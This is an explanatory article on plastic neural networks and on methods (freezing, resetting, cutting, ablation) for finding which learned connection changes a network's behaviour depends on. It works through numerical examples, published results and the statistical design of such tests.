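# Finding critical connections in a trained neural network by freezing their plasticity

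## Networks whose connections keep changing after training

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit has a number called its activity, and each connection has a number called its weight, or strength. To work out a unit's activity, the computer multiplies the activity of each unit that feeds into it by the weight of the connection between them, adds up the products, and usually passes the total through a function such as the hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes any number to between −1 and 1. Some units take their activity from outside the network, from inputs such as pixels, words or the reward an agent has just received. Others are outputs, which produce the network's behaviour, such as a label, a step in a maze or a choice between two pictures.

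A connection influences behaviour only through these sums. Suppose an output unit stands for "picture 1" when its total is positive and "picture 2" when it is negative, and that for some input the total is −0.1. Take one connection into that unit whose sending unit has activity 1. Raising its weight by 0.3 brings the total to +0.2 and reverses the choice, but raising it by 0.05 only brings the total to −0.05, so the choice stays the same. If the sending unit has activity 0, no change to the weight affects the total for this input. The size of a weight change therefore doesn't determine how much the behaviour depends on it.

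Developers usually adjust a network's weights during training and hold them constant once it is in use. In a plastic network, some connections keep changing during use in response to the network's own activity. The name comes from synaptic plasticity, the strengthening and weakening of connections between neurons, which neuroscientists consider the main basis of long-term learning in brains.

### The plastic weight

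In the plastic networks that matter most here, the strength of a connection has a part that stays put and a part that moves. For the connection from unit i to unit j at time t,

effective weight = W_ij + A_ij P_ij(t)

W_ij is the base weight, which stays fixed while the network acts. P_ij(t) is the plastic weight, which starts at zero in each lifetime or episode and changes with experience. A_ij is the plasticity coefficient, a fixed number that sets how strongly the plastic weight counts at that connection. If A_ij = 0, the connection is an ordinary fixed one, and if W_ij = 0, it transmits only through the plastic weight.

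Because P_ij starts at zero, the learned change in a connection at any moment is A_ij P_ij(t), and P_ij alone is not a reliable measure of it. A connection with a large plastic weight P_ij has hardly changed if its coefficient A_ij is close to zero. When the coefficient is negative, the connection loses strength as its plastic weight grows.

Earlier designs mostly gave all connections the same plasticity. In *Learning to learn with backpropagation of Hebbian plasticity*, Miconi (2016) worked out how to tune a separate coefficient for each connection by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter in the direction that reduces the error. His networks were tiny, with patterns of eight elements. In one task, the network had to attach labels to two patterns and then, halfway through the episode, swap them after seeing each new pairing once. Every network that trained successfully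 ended up with negative coefficients on the connections from the pattern inputs, and when Miconi allowed only positive ones, the networks could not learn the swap. He argues that a positive coefficient creates runaway feedback, which makes the first association too strong to erase by the time the labels change, while a negative one shrinks the stored trace until a single presentation can overwrite it.

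Two years later, Miconi, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Differentiable plasticity*, applied the method to networks with about a million connections and two trainable numbers, W and A, for each. Networks with a separate plasticity coefficient for each connection were better at rebuilding half-erased photographs than networks in which all connections shared one trainable coefficient. In a maze with a hidden reward, over 15 runs per condition, the networks with a shared coefficient stalled at a low level of performance, while those with separate coefficients did not. These results suggest that gradient descent makes use of the freedom to make some connections plastic and others not, but they don't identify any one connection as important.

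Plasticity can also be limited to a small part of a network. Miconi and colleagues made only the 320 connections in the last layer plastic, in a network with over 111,000 parameters. In their test, the network was shown five unfamiliar handwritten characters once each and then had to classify a new example of one of them. Its accuracy was 98.3%, close to that of the best methods of the time.

### A Hebbian update with a gate

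What moves the plastic weight is a learning rule, and most of the rules in this literature descend from Donald Hebb's proposal of 1949 that a connection strengthens when the neuron on one side repeatedly helps to make the neuron on the other side fire. Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026), in *AutoHebb*, use a version with a gate. Written for a single connection it is

P_ij(t+1) = λ P_ij(t) + η m(t) x_i(t) x_j(t)

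Here x_i is the activity of the sending unit and x_j that of the receiving unit. Their product is positive when the two have the same sign, negative when their signs differ, and zero when either is zero. The learning rate η sets the size of each step. The factor λ is at most 1, and old changes fade when it is below 1. The gate m(t) is a single number applied to all the plastic connections. When it is zero, the network records nothing new, and when it is negative, the direction of the update reverses.

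η and the coefficient A_ij are easy to confuse. *Backpropamine* (Miconi, Rawal and colleagues, 2020), which first trained gated plastic networks by gradient descent, keeps the plastic weight between −1 and 1, so η controls how fast new information enters and A_ij sets the maximum effect it can have.

The gate is a simplified stand-in for chemicals such as dopamine. Frémaux and Gerstner (2016), in *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules*, define a three-factor rule as one in which the change at a synapse depends on the activity of the sending neuron, the activity of the receiving neuron and a modulating signal that many synapses usually share. According to Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018) in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, when two connected neurons in the brain are active together, they leave a flag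 at the synapse, and its strength changes only if the modulating signal arrives at the same time or soon afterwards. Some artificial networks copy this with an eligibility trace, a fading average of the recent products x_i x_j, which the gate then writes into P_ij.

Designs differ in where the gate comes from. In *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (Miconi, 2023), the gate is the reward itself, which multiplies the trace. In *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly* (Miconi and Kay, 2023), the network computes the gate from its own activity, and reward is just another input, with no built-in effect on the connections. Levine and colleagues compute the gate with a small separate network that receives the activity of the main network's last hidden layer, along with a 1 for a correct answer or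 a 0 for a wrong one. When the gate depends on the network's own activity, interfering with one connection can alter the gate and, through it, what all the other connections learn.

Levine and colleagues used the rule in networks trained to infer a ranking. The network receives pairs of neighbouring items, gets feedback on whether each choice was right, and must later compare items that were never shown together. The researchers then removed parts until they had a minimal version with a single output unit. Its base weights are +1 for each element of the first item and −1 for each element of the second, so the output is the first item's score minus the second's, and a positive output can mean that the first item ranks higher. In the idealised form, the gate is 0 after a correct answer and −1 after a wrong one.

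The original items had 100 elements, but this example uses two. Item A is (+1, −1), item B is (+1, +1), and A ranks higher. All coefficients are 1, all plastic weights start at 0, there is no decay, and η is 0.5. The first output is 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −2, which is wrong, so the gate is −1. The update for the first connection is 0.5 × (−1) × (+1) × (−2) = +1, which raises its effective weight from 1 to 2.

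| Connection from | Sending activity | Weight before | Learned change | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A, element 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Item A, element 2 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Item B, element 1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Item B, element 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

When the same pair is shown again, the output is +2, so one trial has reversed the choice. All four connections changed by the same amount, but the new choice does not depend on any single one of them. If any one weight is held at its old value, the output is +1, which is still correct.

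### Two processes that both go by the name of training

A plastic network can be "trained" in two senses. A slow outer process, external to the network, sets W and A. Then, during the network's lifetime, its own plasticity changes P. In this arrangement, called meta-learning or "learning to learn", the outer process optimises the fixed parameters so that the inner process learns new tasks well.

The outer process can be gradient descent. Miconi and Kay's network of 200 units goes through episodes of 30 trials, each episode with a new ranking to learn. After each episode, gradient descent adjusts W, A and the other fixed parameters so that the network should learn slightly better in the next one, and the plastic weights are reset to zero. The network therefore keeps its ability to learn rankings but not the rankings themselves. Miconi and Kay use "training" only for the outer process and "learning"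 only for the inner one.

It can also be evolution, as in Miconi's 2023 experiment. A lifetime there lasts 400 trials, or 20,000 time steps, which he judged too long for computing gradients. Instead, in each generation he made 500 randomly altered copies of the network, ran each copy for a lifetime, and moved W and A towards the alterations that led to fewer errors over the last 100 trials. Before evolution the network learned very little in a lifetime. After 1,000 generations it could learn to judge whether two successive signals were the same, a task not used in its evolution, from the signals and rewards alone.

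A freezing test acts on the inner process. It stops P_ij from changing at one or a few connections, while W_ij and A_ij keep their values and all other plastic weights can still change. The word "freeze" has other meanings in the same papers. When Miconi froze his 2016 networks for the last 500 episodes, he stopped the outer process, and plasticity continued within each episode. Levine and colleagues froze all the plastic weights before the final questions, so that correct answers about unseen pairs could come only from what the network had learned about neighbouring pairs. Neither procedure was meant to identify which connections a behaviour depends on.

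Removing some plasticity and running the outer process again indicates what some network of a given design needs to do the task. But it too leaves open which connections an existing network relies on, because the outer process can find a new solution each time. Miconi did this in 2023, evolving networks with no plasticity, and they failed even on an easier set-up. Levine and colleagues found their minimal network in a similar way, by retraining with progressively fewer parts.

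### Ordinary training and fine-tuning

Most networks have no plasticity of their own, so their weights change only when a developer trains them. The same description still fits if the base weight is the weight before training, the coefficient is 1, and the plastic weight is the sum of all updates so far. The learned change is then the final weight minus the initial weight. The most useful case is fine-tuning, in which a developer further trains a working network on a narrower set of examples. If a weight was 0.30 before fine-tuning and 0.34 after it, the learned change is +0.04, and one can ask whether the network would show the new behaviour without that change.

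Duan, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Hebbian and Gradient-based Plasticity Enables Robust Memory and Rapid Learning in RNNs*, compare Hebbian plasticity with a gradient-based form that resembles ordinary training. Each weight in their plastic layers is the sum of a static part and a plastic part, which starts at zero and follows either a Hebbian rule or a gradient rule. A coefficient scales each update as it is added, so the plastic part is itself the learned change and needs no further scaling. The Hebbian rule suited several memory and association tasks, and the gradient rule did better when the network had to infer a mathematical function from a few examples. Unlike in ordinary training, the gradient comes from a target that the network generates for itself, without access to the right answers. MAML, a meta-learning method that Miconi and colleagues (2018) discuss, is closer to ordinary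 training because its inner process is fine-tuning. Its outer process looks for base weights from which a few steps of ordinary gradient descent, sometimes only one, are enough to learn a new task.

Some differences do matter for a freezing test. A gated Hebbian rule broadcasts one signal to every connection, while gradient descent computes a separate update for each weight based on how changing it would affect the error. The starting weights also differ. Before fine-tuning, they already support a range of skills, so the learned change contains only what the extra training added. A network trained from scratch starts with random weights, so the learned change contains everything the network can do.

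### Which of the changes matter

Miconi's evolved network of 2023 has 70 units, each connected to every unit including itself, for a total of 4,900 connections. At the end of a lifetime in one representative run, the plastic weights lay between −0.11 and 0.11, and the coefficients reached 1.83 at most. If both ranges describe the same network, no learned change was larger than about 0.2, while the base weights ran from −1.60 to 1.77. These small changes enabled the network to do a task it could not do before. Miconi found no obvious structure in the matrix of plastic weights.

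The learning rule gives a reason to expect that. A Hebbian update changes every plastic connection whose two ends are active while the gate is open, whether or not the connection contributes to the answer, so a lifetime of learning changes irrelevant connections along with relevant ones. Gradient descent is more selective at each step, but it reduces the average error over all the training examples, so a large learned change may support some behaviour other than the one under study. Even a complete list of the changes therefore doesn't show which of the thousands of changed connections a given behaviour depends on. Finding them requires intervening on the connections and observing what happens to the behaviour.

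The question belongs to interpretability, the study of how the internal parts of a trained network produce its behaviour. Levine and colleagues want to know the role of each component because that could help engineers improve the learning algorithm and let neuroscientists derive testable predictions about brains. The question also matters in practice because examining a network's original weights cannot explain what it learns later, whether during use or through fine-tuning after release. If a new behaviour depends on a few learned changes, a researcher could monitor those connections or undo the changes without altering the rest of the network. Neither approach is likely to work if the behaviour depends on small contributions from thousands of changes.

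## Freezing, cutting and resetting a connection

A researcher can test a connection by stopping it from changing, undoing its change, or removing it. Each intervention lets the researcher compare the network with a different counterfactual.

- **Freezing before learning** holds the connection at its initial strength while all the others learn. It measures how well the network would have learned if this connection could not change.
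- **Freezing after learning** holds the connection at its learned strength from then on. It measures how much any further learning needs this connection to change.
- **Resetting after learning** returns the connection to its initial strength and leaves all the others as they are. It measures how much the finished network relies on the connection's learned change.
- **Cutting** sets the connection's whole strength to zero. It measures how much the finished network relies on the connection, wherever its strength came from.

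### One network, four answers

Suppose an output unit receives two connections, with weights w1 and w2, from units whose activity is always 1, and its output is w1 + w2. The target is 1, and the weights start at 0.3 and 0.1, so the output is 0.4 and the error (target minus output) is 0.6. Gradient descent on half the squared error changes each weight by the learning rate times the error times the sending unit's activity. Since both activities are 1, the two weights always change by the same amount, and learning ends when each has increased by 0.3.

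| Intervention on connection 1 | Final w1 | Final w2 | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Freezing before learning | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Freezing after learning | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Resetting after learning | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Cutting after learning | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Cutting connection 1 removes its full strength of 0.6, while resetting it removes only the 0.3 it gained during learning. Freezing it before learning leaves no final error, because connection 2 keeps adjusting until it reaches 0.7. Freezing it after learning has no effect until the task changes. If the target then moved to 1.5, connection 2 would have to rise to 0.9 alone, whereas without the freeze connections 1 and 2 would rise to 0.85 and 0.65.

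These results are consistent with one another. The finished network relies on connection 1's learned change for half of what it gained, but it would have reached the same output if that connection had never been able to change. Whether the connection counts as critical therefore depends on the intervention.

Freezing a connection before learning causes lasting error only when the other connections can't compensate. If the second sending unit were silent, w2 would never receive an update. The output would start at 0.3, and with connection 1 frozen, the error would stay at 0.7. How often other connections compensate in real networks has to be measured.

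The researcher also has to measure the effect of a reset before the network learns anything more. If learning continued after the reset in the example, both weights would rise and the error of 0.3 would disappear again. A plastic network keeps learning while in use, so the researcher has to stop all plasticity during the test, as Levine and colleagues did before their final questions about unseen pairs.

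### Setting the plasticity coefficient to zero

The effective weight of a plastic connection is W_ij + A_ij P_ij(t). P_ij is zero at the start of a lifetime, so the initial strength is W_ij. A researcher can freeze the connection before learning by setting A_ij to zero at that moment, which keeps the effective weight at W_ij however much P_ij changes.

If the researcher sets A_ij to zero at a time T after learning, the connection is reset: its effective weight falls at once from W_ij + A_ij P_ij(T) to W_ij. In the example, W_ij is 0.3, A_ij is 1 and P_ij(T) is 0.3, so the effective weight drops from 0.6 to 0.3. Miconi and colleagues describe a connection whose coefficient is zero as fully fixed, which is accurate if the coefficient is zero throughout the network's lifetime. Setting it to zero partway through erases everything the connection has learned and fixes its weight at W_ij. To cut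 the connection, the researcher has to set W_ij to zero as well.

Freezing a connection after learning requires a different step. The researcher has to hold P_ij at its current value and skip the whole update. Setting the connection's learning rate η to zero isn't enough in the gated Hebbian rule, because the decay factor λ still applies. With λ at 0.9, a plastic weight of 0.3 shrinks to about 0.10 in ten steps, so the connection is gradually reset instead of frozen.

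P_ij also keeps accumulating while A_ij is zero. It doesn't affect the network's activity during that time, but if the researcher later restores A_ij, the connection's strength jumps to a value that includes whatever P_ij accumulated in the meantime. Holding P_ij at zero as well avoids the jump.

### A frozen weight that still moves

Ordinary training can leak in the same way. Many developers train with AdamW, a form of gradient descent that also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, a procedure known as weight decay. Written for one weight, with δ for the strength of the decay, the update is

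new weight = old weight − η × (gradient term) − η × δ × (old weight)

Setting the gradient to zero removes the middle term but not the last one. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) overlooked this in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*. They had added 32,000 new vocabulary entries to a language model with about 30 billion parameters, and wanted to train only the weights of those entries. The weights of the old entries, which were supposed to stay frozen, drifted by about 4% over 8,000 steps. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible of four continuations, accuracy was 79.0% in the original model, 71.5% after the new entries were added, and 34.0% after this training. Guessing would give 25%.

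To fix this, they copied the old weights before each step, restored them immediately afterwards, and checked that the two versions matched bit for bit. The same precaution suits a test of one connection. It also stops momentum, the running average of past gradients that these optimisers use, from moving a weight for some steps after its gradient has become zero.

### When learning time is limited

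In the example, freezing connection 1 before learning did no lasting harm because learning could continue for as long as necessary. With a learning rate of 0.25 and both connections plastic, each step adds a quarter of the current error to each weight, so the output rises by half the error and the error halves. With one connection frozen, the output rises by only a quarter of the error, so three quarters of the error remains after each step.

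| Steps | Error, both plastic | Error, connection 1 frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.0375 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.0006 | 0.03 |

Freezing connection 1 slows learning but doesn't change the network's final ability. After four steps, the frozen network has about five times the error of the untouched one, and a researcher who looked only at that point might conclude that the task depends on connection 1's ability to change. After ten steps, however, the frozen network has passed the accuracy that the untouched one had after four, and doubling the learning rate of connection 2 removes the difference between them.

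Tests nearly always have a time limit, such as the 400-trial lifetime of Miconi's evolved networks or the set number of steps in a fine-tuning run. Recording the error throughout learning, and letting the frozen network keep learning past the usual end, helps to distinguish slower learning from a worse final result. If the frozen network's error eventually falls to that of the untouched network, the connection affected speed. If it levels off higher, the remaining connections could not reach the same error under that learning rule. Running longer is less informative for a plastic network, because the outer process optimised it for a lifetime of a particular length and it may behave differently beyond that.

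### Why cutting mixes old strength with new

A connection's strength after learning is its initial strength plus its learned change, and cutting removes both. Cutting connection 1 leaves an error of 0.6, of which 0.3 comes from its initial strength and 0.3 from its learned change. Cutting connection 2 leaves an error of 0.4. Cutting therefore makes connection 1 look more important, although both connections learned the same amount and resetting either one leaves an error of 0.3.

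The two interventions can give opposite results. A connection that stays at 0.5 throughout learning has no learned change to undo, but cutting it may ruin the behaviour. Cutting a connection that fell from 0.3 to 0 during learning has no effect, though the behaviour may depend on its having been weakened. In Miconi's evolved network, the largest base weights were many times the size of any learned change, so cutting a strong connection would mainly measure what evolution had put in place before the lifetime began.

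In the example, another way to isolate the learned change is to cut the connection in the untrained network too, and subtract the resulting increase in error from the increase after learning. Cutting connection 1 raises the error by 0.3 before learning, from 0.6 to 0.9, and by 0.6 after learning. The difference is 0.3, the same as the increase from resetting the connection. This works because the output is a plain sum. In a network with several layers and squashing functions, the effect of the initial strength depends on what the other connections have learned since, so the subtraction no longer isolates the learned change.

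Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, provide evidence that zero and the initial value are different reference points, though only for large sets of weights, not single ones. They studied a pruning method that trains a network, freezes the weights that ended up smallest, returns the others to their initial values and trains again. On small image-recognition networks, freezing the selected weights at zero gave significantly better results than freezing them at their initial values, except in some cases where the method had frozen a very large share of the weights.

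The researchers explained this by suggesting that training was already moving most of the selected weights towards zero, so setting them to zero achieved part of what training would have. They tested this by freezing a selected weight at zero only if training had moved it towards zero, and at its initial value otherwise. The resulting networks did about as well as those with all the selected weights frozen at zero, and better when the share of selected weights was high.

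Zhou and colleagues then cut weights from untrained networks, whose weights are random and which recognise handwritten digits no better than chance (10%). Accuracy rose to as much as 80%, though the remaining weights were left unchanged. To choose which weights to keep, they trained a copy of the same network and picked those that ended up large and had not changed sign. The choice therefore relied on information from training. Still, the cuts gave the untrained network an ability it did not have before, so cutting can't be the same as removing what a network has learned.

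### Ordinary ablation of units

Most ablation studies in machine learning remove something larger than a connection. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy, then removed one unit at a time by setting all its incoming weights to zero. For a unit in the first hidden layer, that means cutting 784 connections at once. Removing one of the 20 units in this layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points overall and by more than 80 points on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, while removing another lowered overall accuracy by only 1.4 points. A third removal lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on fives by 5.7 points.

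These figures measure what a whole unit contributes to the finished network. They don't show how much each of the unit's 784 connections contributes, or how much of the total comes from the unit's initial random weights. To measure the effect of learning on that unit, a researcher would instead reset its incoming weights to their initial values.

Zero is also a questionable replacement value for a removed component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component, and lists alternatives such as the component's average activity or its activity on another input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can harm performance. It deletes the information the component carried about the current input, and it may also "spoof" later parts of the network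 by feeding them a value that suggests a different input or conflicts with their other inputs.

To reduce the spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component's activity with whichever constant does the least damage. They tested this on attention heads and other large components of GPT-2-small, a language model from 2019, using a task where the model completes a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the loss under the best constant was 11.1% of the loss under zero. Any constant deletes the same information, so the rest of the damage came from the choice of zero.

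By this standard, the effect of cutting connection 1 in the example is entirely an artefact. Its sending unit is always at 1, so the connection contributes 0.6 whatever the input, and replacing that contribution with a constant 0.6 would change nothing. This conclusion is right if the question is what information flows through the connection, but it leaves open whether learning had to raise the connection's strength from 0.3 to 0.6. Resetting addresses that question by returning the connection to a strength it once had. However, it has a weakness similar to spoofing, because it combines one old strength with many new ones, and the network never had that combination during learning.

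### Resetting whole layers

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) ran the best-known reset experiments, which tested entire layers. They saved a network's weights before training and after every pass through the training data. After training, they returned one layer to its initial weights, kept the others at their final values, and measured the error on test images without retraining. In a second version, they gave the layer new random weights drawn from the same distribution as its initial ones. They called a layer "critical" if resetting it seriously harmed performance and "ambient" if the harm was negligible. They set no fixed threshold because the difference was usually sharp.

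In a network with three hidden layers of 256 units, trained on handwritten digits, resetting the first layer to its initial weights greatly reduced accuracy, while resetting any one of the later layers reduced it very little. Replacing any layer's weights with fresh random ones lowered accuracy to the level of guessing. The network therefore depended on the particular initial weights of the later layers, because the rest of it had adapted to them, but it did not need the changes training had made to any one of those layers, even though a middle layer has 65,536 weights. An experiment that only removed or scrambled layers would have made all of them appear indispensable.

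Wider networks tolerated resets better, and networks trained on a harder set of images tolerated them worse. ResNets are deep networks made of blocks that the signal can also bypass. Their critical blocks were spread through the network, often at the start of a group of blocks. The blocks that tolerated a reset also tolerated fresh random weights, perhaps because most of the signal takes the bypass.

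Zhang and colleagues also compared resetting with freezing. In one condition, they trained the network normally, then reset a single block, and averaged the results over all blocks except the first in each group. In another, they froze all of those blocks at their random initial weights and trained the rest of the network. In a third, they removed the blocks before training. The figures are test error rates in per cent for two collections of photographs.

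| Images and network | Untouched | One block reset (average) | All blocks frozen before training | All blocks removed before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ResNet50 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR10, ResNet101 | 8.53 | 8.87 | 9.21 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR10, ResNet152 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet, ResNet101 | 32.78 | 33.84 | 36.03 | 41.50 |
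| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

The reset column can't be compared directly with the other two because it shows the effect of resetting one block at a time. A fair comparison requires resetting all the same blocks together, and Zhang and colleagues report that this did far more harm than freezing them together before training. The two-connection example shows the same pattern on a small scale. When the blocks are frozen from the start, the rest of the network learns to work with them as they are, but a reset comes after the rest has adapted to their learned weights.

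Some layers could be reset one at a time with little harm to performance, but resetting them together was generally harmful. The researchers could still reset about half of them with little loss by choosing every other layer. This points to redundancy among the layers, and it means that resets that are harmless individually are not necessarily safe to combine.

The effect of a reset also depends on which point in training the weights come from. In some of Zhang and colleagues' ResNets, resetting a layer to the weights it had after the first pass through the data did more harm than resetting it to its random starting weights. They suspect that the first pass made large changes that later training partly reversed.

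Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, repeated the experiment at a finer scale, resetting single convolutional layers within the blocks of a ResNet with 18 layers. One was clearly critical, while most of the others could go back to their initial weights with little effect on the training error. They also made the reset gradual. With θ⁰ for a layer's initial weights and θᶠ for its final ones, they set the layer to

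θ^α = (1 − α) θ⁰ + α θᶠ

and moved α from 1 down to 0. The error grew steadily along the way, faster for critical layers than for others. In the two-connection example, the same procedure gives w1 = 0.3 + 0.3α and an error of 0.3(1 − α). If the largest acceptable error is 0.1, α can fall only to 2/3, so the connection can give up a third of its learned change.

Their measure of a layer's criticality combines this distance with sensitivity to noise. For a chosen error limit, it is the smallest possible value of

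α² ‖θᶠ − θ⁰‖² / σ²

where σ is the size of random noise added to the layer at θ^α, and the average training error has to stay within the limit. A layer scores low if it can go most of the way back and withstand a lot of noise when it gets there. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) applied the measure to networks trained on chest X-rays, and found that the final layer became critical when training started from an already trained network. That is what one would expect, since the final layer has to learn the new labels.

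### Resetting part of a fine-tuned network

In fine-tuning, the initial weights are a more useful reference point for resets because they belong to a working network. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts blocks of layers from the original language model into the fine-tuned one, which resets those layers, and also does the reverse.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, reset large sets of individual weights instead. They fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-3-8B to answer factual questions, then returned the weights that had changed most to their original values. In one case, they fine-tuned it on 1,920 facts that the original model had never completed correctly. Resetting the 20% of weights that had changed most, which accounted for about 92% of the total change, raised accuracy from 45.0% to 54.8%.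 A learned change can therefore impair a behaviour, so a test should record whether resetting it improves or worsens performance, and by how much.

When Ye and colleagues reset 60% of the weights, accuracy fell to 1.5%. The reset undid almost 99% of the total change, so the network was very close to the original one. Accuracy may have fallen because the last small changes to be undone contained the knowledge, or because the model no longer gave its answers in the expected form, which fine-tuning also teaches.

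The choice of metric can hide the effect of a reset. Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on four image-classification tasks and reset one group of weights at a time. On a task with financial charts, fine-tuning had raised accuracy from 13.6% to 98.5%. Resetting the weights that determine what the model's attention heads pass on left accuracy at 98.5%, but the average margin, the score of the correct label minus that of its closest rival, fell from 7.58 to 6.06. The reset had weakened most of the answers without making enough of them wrong to change the accuracy.

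Resetting the same group lowered accuracy by 6.1 points on a harder task, telling types of aircraft apart. Liao and colleagues also tried the opposite on the chart task, keeping the changes in that group and resetting all the others. The model still had about 81% of its gain in accuracy, so the group had learned enough to do most of the task, even though resetting it had not lowered accuracy there.

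## Testing connections one at a time

A researcher can work out the effect of a freeze by hand when there are only two connections. In a trained network with thousands, the researcher has to freeze a connection and run the network, and the effect is often smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The procedure below therefore compares each altered network with an untouched copy that goes through the same experiences.

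1. State the behaviour and a number that measures it, such as the share of correct answers over the last 100 trials. Decide at this point how large a difference will count as critical.
2. Copy the trained network.
3. Freeze or reset one connection in the copy.
4. Run the copy and the untouched network on the same tasks with the same random seeds.
5. Subtract the untouched network's score from the copy's.
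6. Repeat over many seeds and tasks, and average the differences.
7. Discard the copy and start again with the next connection.
8. Compare any connection that has a large effect with randomly chosen connections of similar strength and similar learned change.
9. Test the connections that stand out again, on new seeds.

Step 3 comes at the start of the lifetime for a freeze before learning and at the end for a reset. In the test after a reset, plasticity stays off in both networks. Running the whole procedure once with no intervention is a useful check. The difference should be exactly zero, and if it isn't, something other than the intervention differs between the two runs.

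### Running the same lifetime twice

A random seed is the number from which a computer generates a sequence of random numbers, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. In Miconi's evolved network of 2023, the stimuli are random, and each unit has a 10% chance at every time step of receiving a random jolt to its activity. The learning rule depends on these jolts. Two lifetimes with different seeds can therefore end with different errors even if nobody has altered the network.

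Suppose the error at the end of a lifetime varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.10, and freezing one connection raises that error by 0.02 on average. If the researcher runs 500 lifetimes with the freeze and 500 unrelated ones without it, the standard error of the difference is 0.10 × √(2/500), or about 0.0063, so the effect is 3.2 standard errors. Now suppose the two sets share their seeds, and the errors in matching lifetimes have a correlation of 0.9. The standard deviation of the difference within each pair is then 0.10 × √(2 × (1 − 0.9)), or about 0.045, and the standard error of the mean difference is 0.002. With the same amount of computing, the effect is now 10 standard errors.

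*Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* matched runs in this way, but switched off plasticity in a whole simulated network. It repeated earlier simulations without plasticity, keeping the random seed, initial weights, mapping from sensors to movements and duration the same, but only for simulations in which learning had succeeded. A run chosen for its success probably owes some of that success to luck, so almost any change will tend to make it worse. Repeating the failed runs as well would avoid this bias.

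Matching also helps less once two runs have diverged. Miconi's stimuli don't depend on the network's answers, so the altered copy sees the same sequence as the untouched network. In a game, one different move changes what the network sees afterward. Using separate random number generators for the environment and the network at least prevents an extra draw in one from shifting the other.

Running more lifetimes makes the result more certain for one network, but it can't show that the result holds for others, since the outer process can find a different solution each time it runs. The connection from unit 12 to unit 40 in one network has no special relation to the connection with the same numbers in another. Researchers can still compare overall patterns across networks, such as the share of connections that are critical.

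### Effect sizes and false positives

An average rise of 0.02 in the error is hard to interpret without knowing how much the network normally improves. If learning lowers the error from 0.50 to 0.10, freezing the connection removes 5% of that improvement. The threshold for a critical connection is easiest to interpret as a percentage of this kind. Many studies also report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets (2026), in *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks*, used it to compare Hebbian plasticity with its reverse, in which connections weaken when the units at both ends are active together. They switched plasticity on in whole networks that balance a pole on a cart, and ran each network for 20 episodes with fixed seeds. Among networks of moderate to nearly perfect skill, the reversed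 rule did better by 0.53 to 0.64 standard deviations.

In the matched design, the rise of 0.02 is 0.2 standard deviations of the error itself, but 0.45 standard deviations of the paired difference. The second figure determines how many lifetimes the test needs, but its larger size doesn't mean the connection is more important to the behaviour.

Freezing a connection, like resetting it, may improve performance, so the test should measure both gains and losses. In Medvid and colleagues' experiments, plasticity harmed 1.3% of the weakest networks and 48.5% of the nearly perfect ones.

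Testing every connection can also produce many false positives. By convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme in fewer than 5% of cases. Even if none of the 4,900 connections in Miconi's network mattered, this threshold would flag about 245 of them (4,900 × 0.05).

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 4,900 tests, the threshold becomes about 0.00001, so an effect must reach roughly 4.4 standard errors instead of 2. The effect of 10 standard errors from matched seeds would pass easily, but the effect of 3.2 from unmatched seeds would not. The correction can change a conclusion even with few tests. Medvid and colleagues found that letting plasticity evolve along with a network's structure gave slightly worse results on a second task, but the p-value rose from 0.033 to 0.10 after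 correction.

A threshold this strict also limits the methods a researcher can use. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) cut the 51 connections of a small game-playing network one at a time. They tested each result by bootstrapping, which means resampling the observed scores many times to see how much the average varies by chance. They drew 10,000 samples, which is enough for 51 tests, where the corrected threshold is about 0.001. With 4,900 tests, the threshold is about 1 in 100,000, a probability too small to measure with 10,000 samples.

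A strict threshold also misses real effects. With 500 matched lifetimes per connection, the corrected test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.24 standard deviations of the paired difference. In the example, that is a rise in error of about 0.01. If the network's gain of 0.40 came from 4,900 equal contributions, each would be less than 0.0001, too small for the sweep to detect. A sweep can therefore produce no significant results even when the behaviour depends on many connections.

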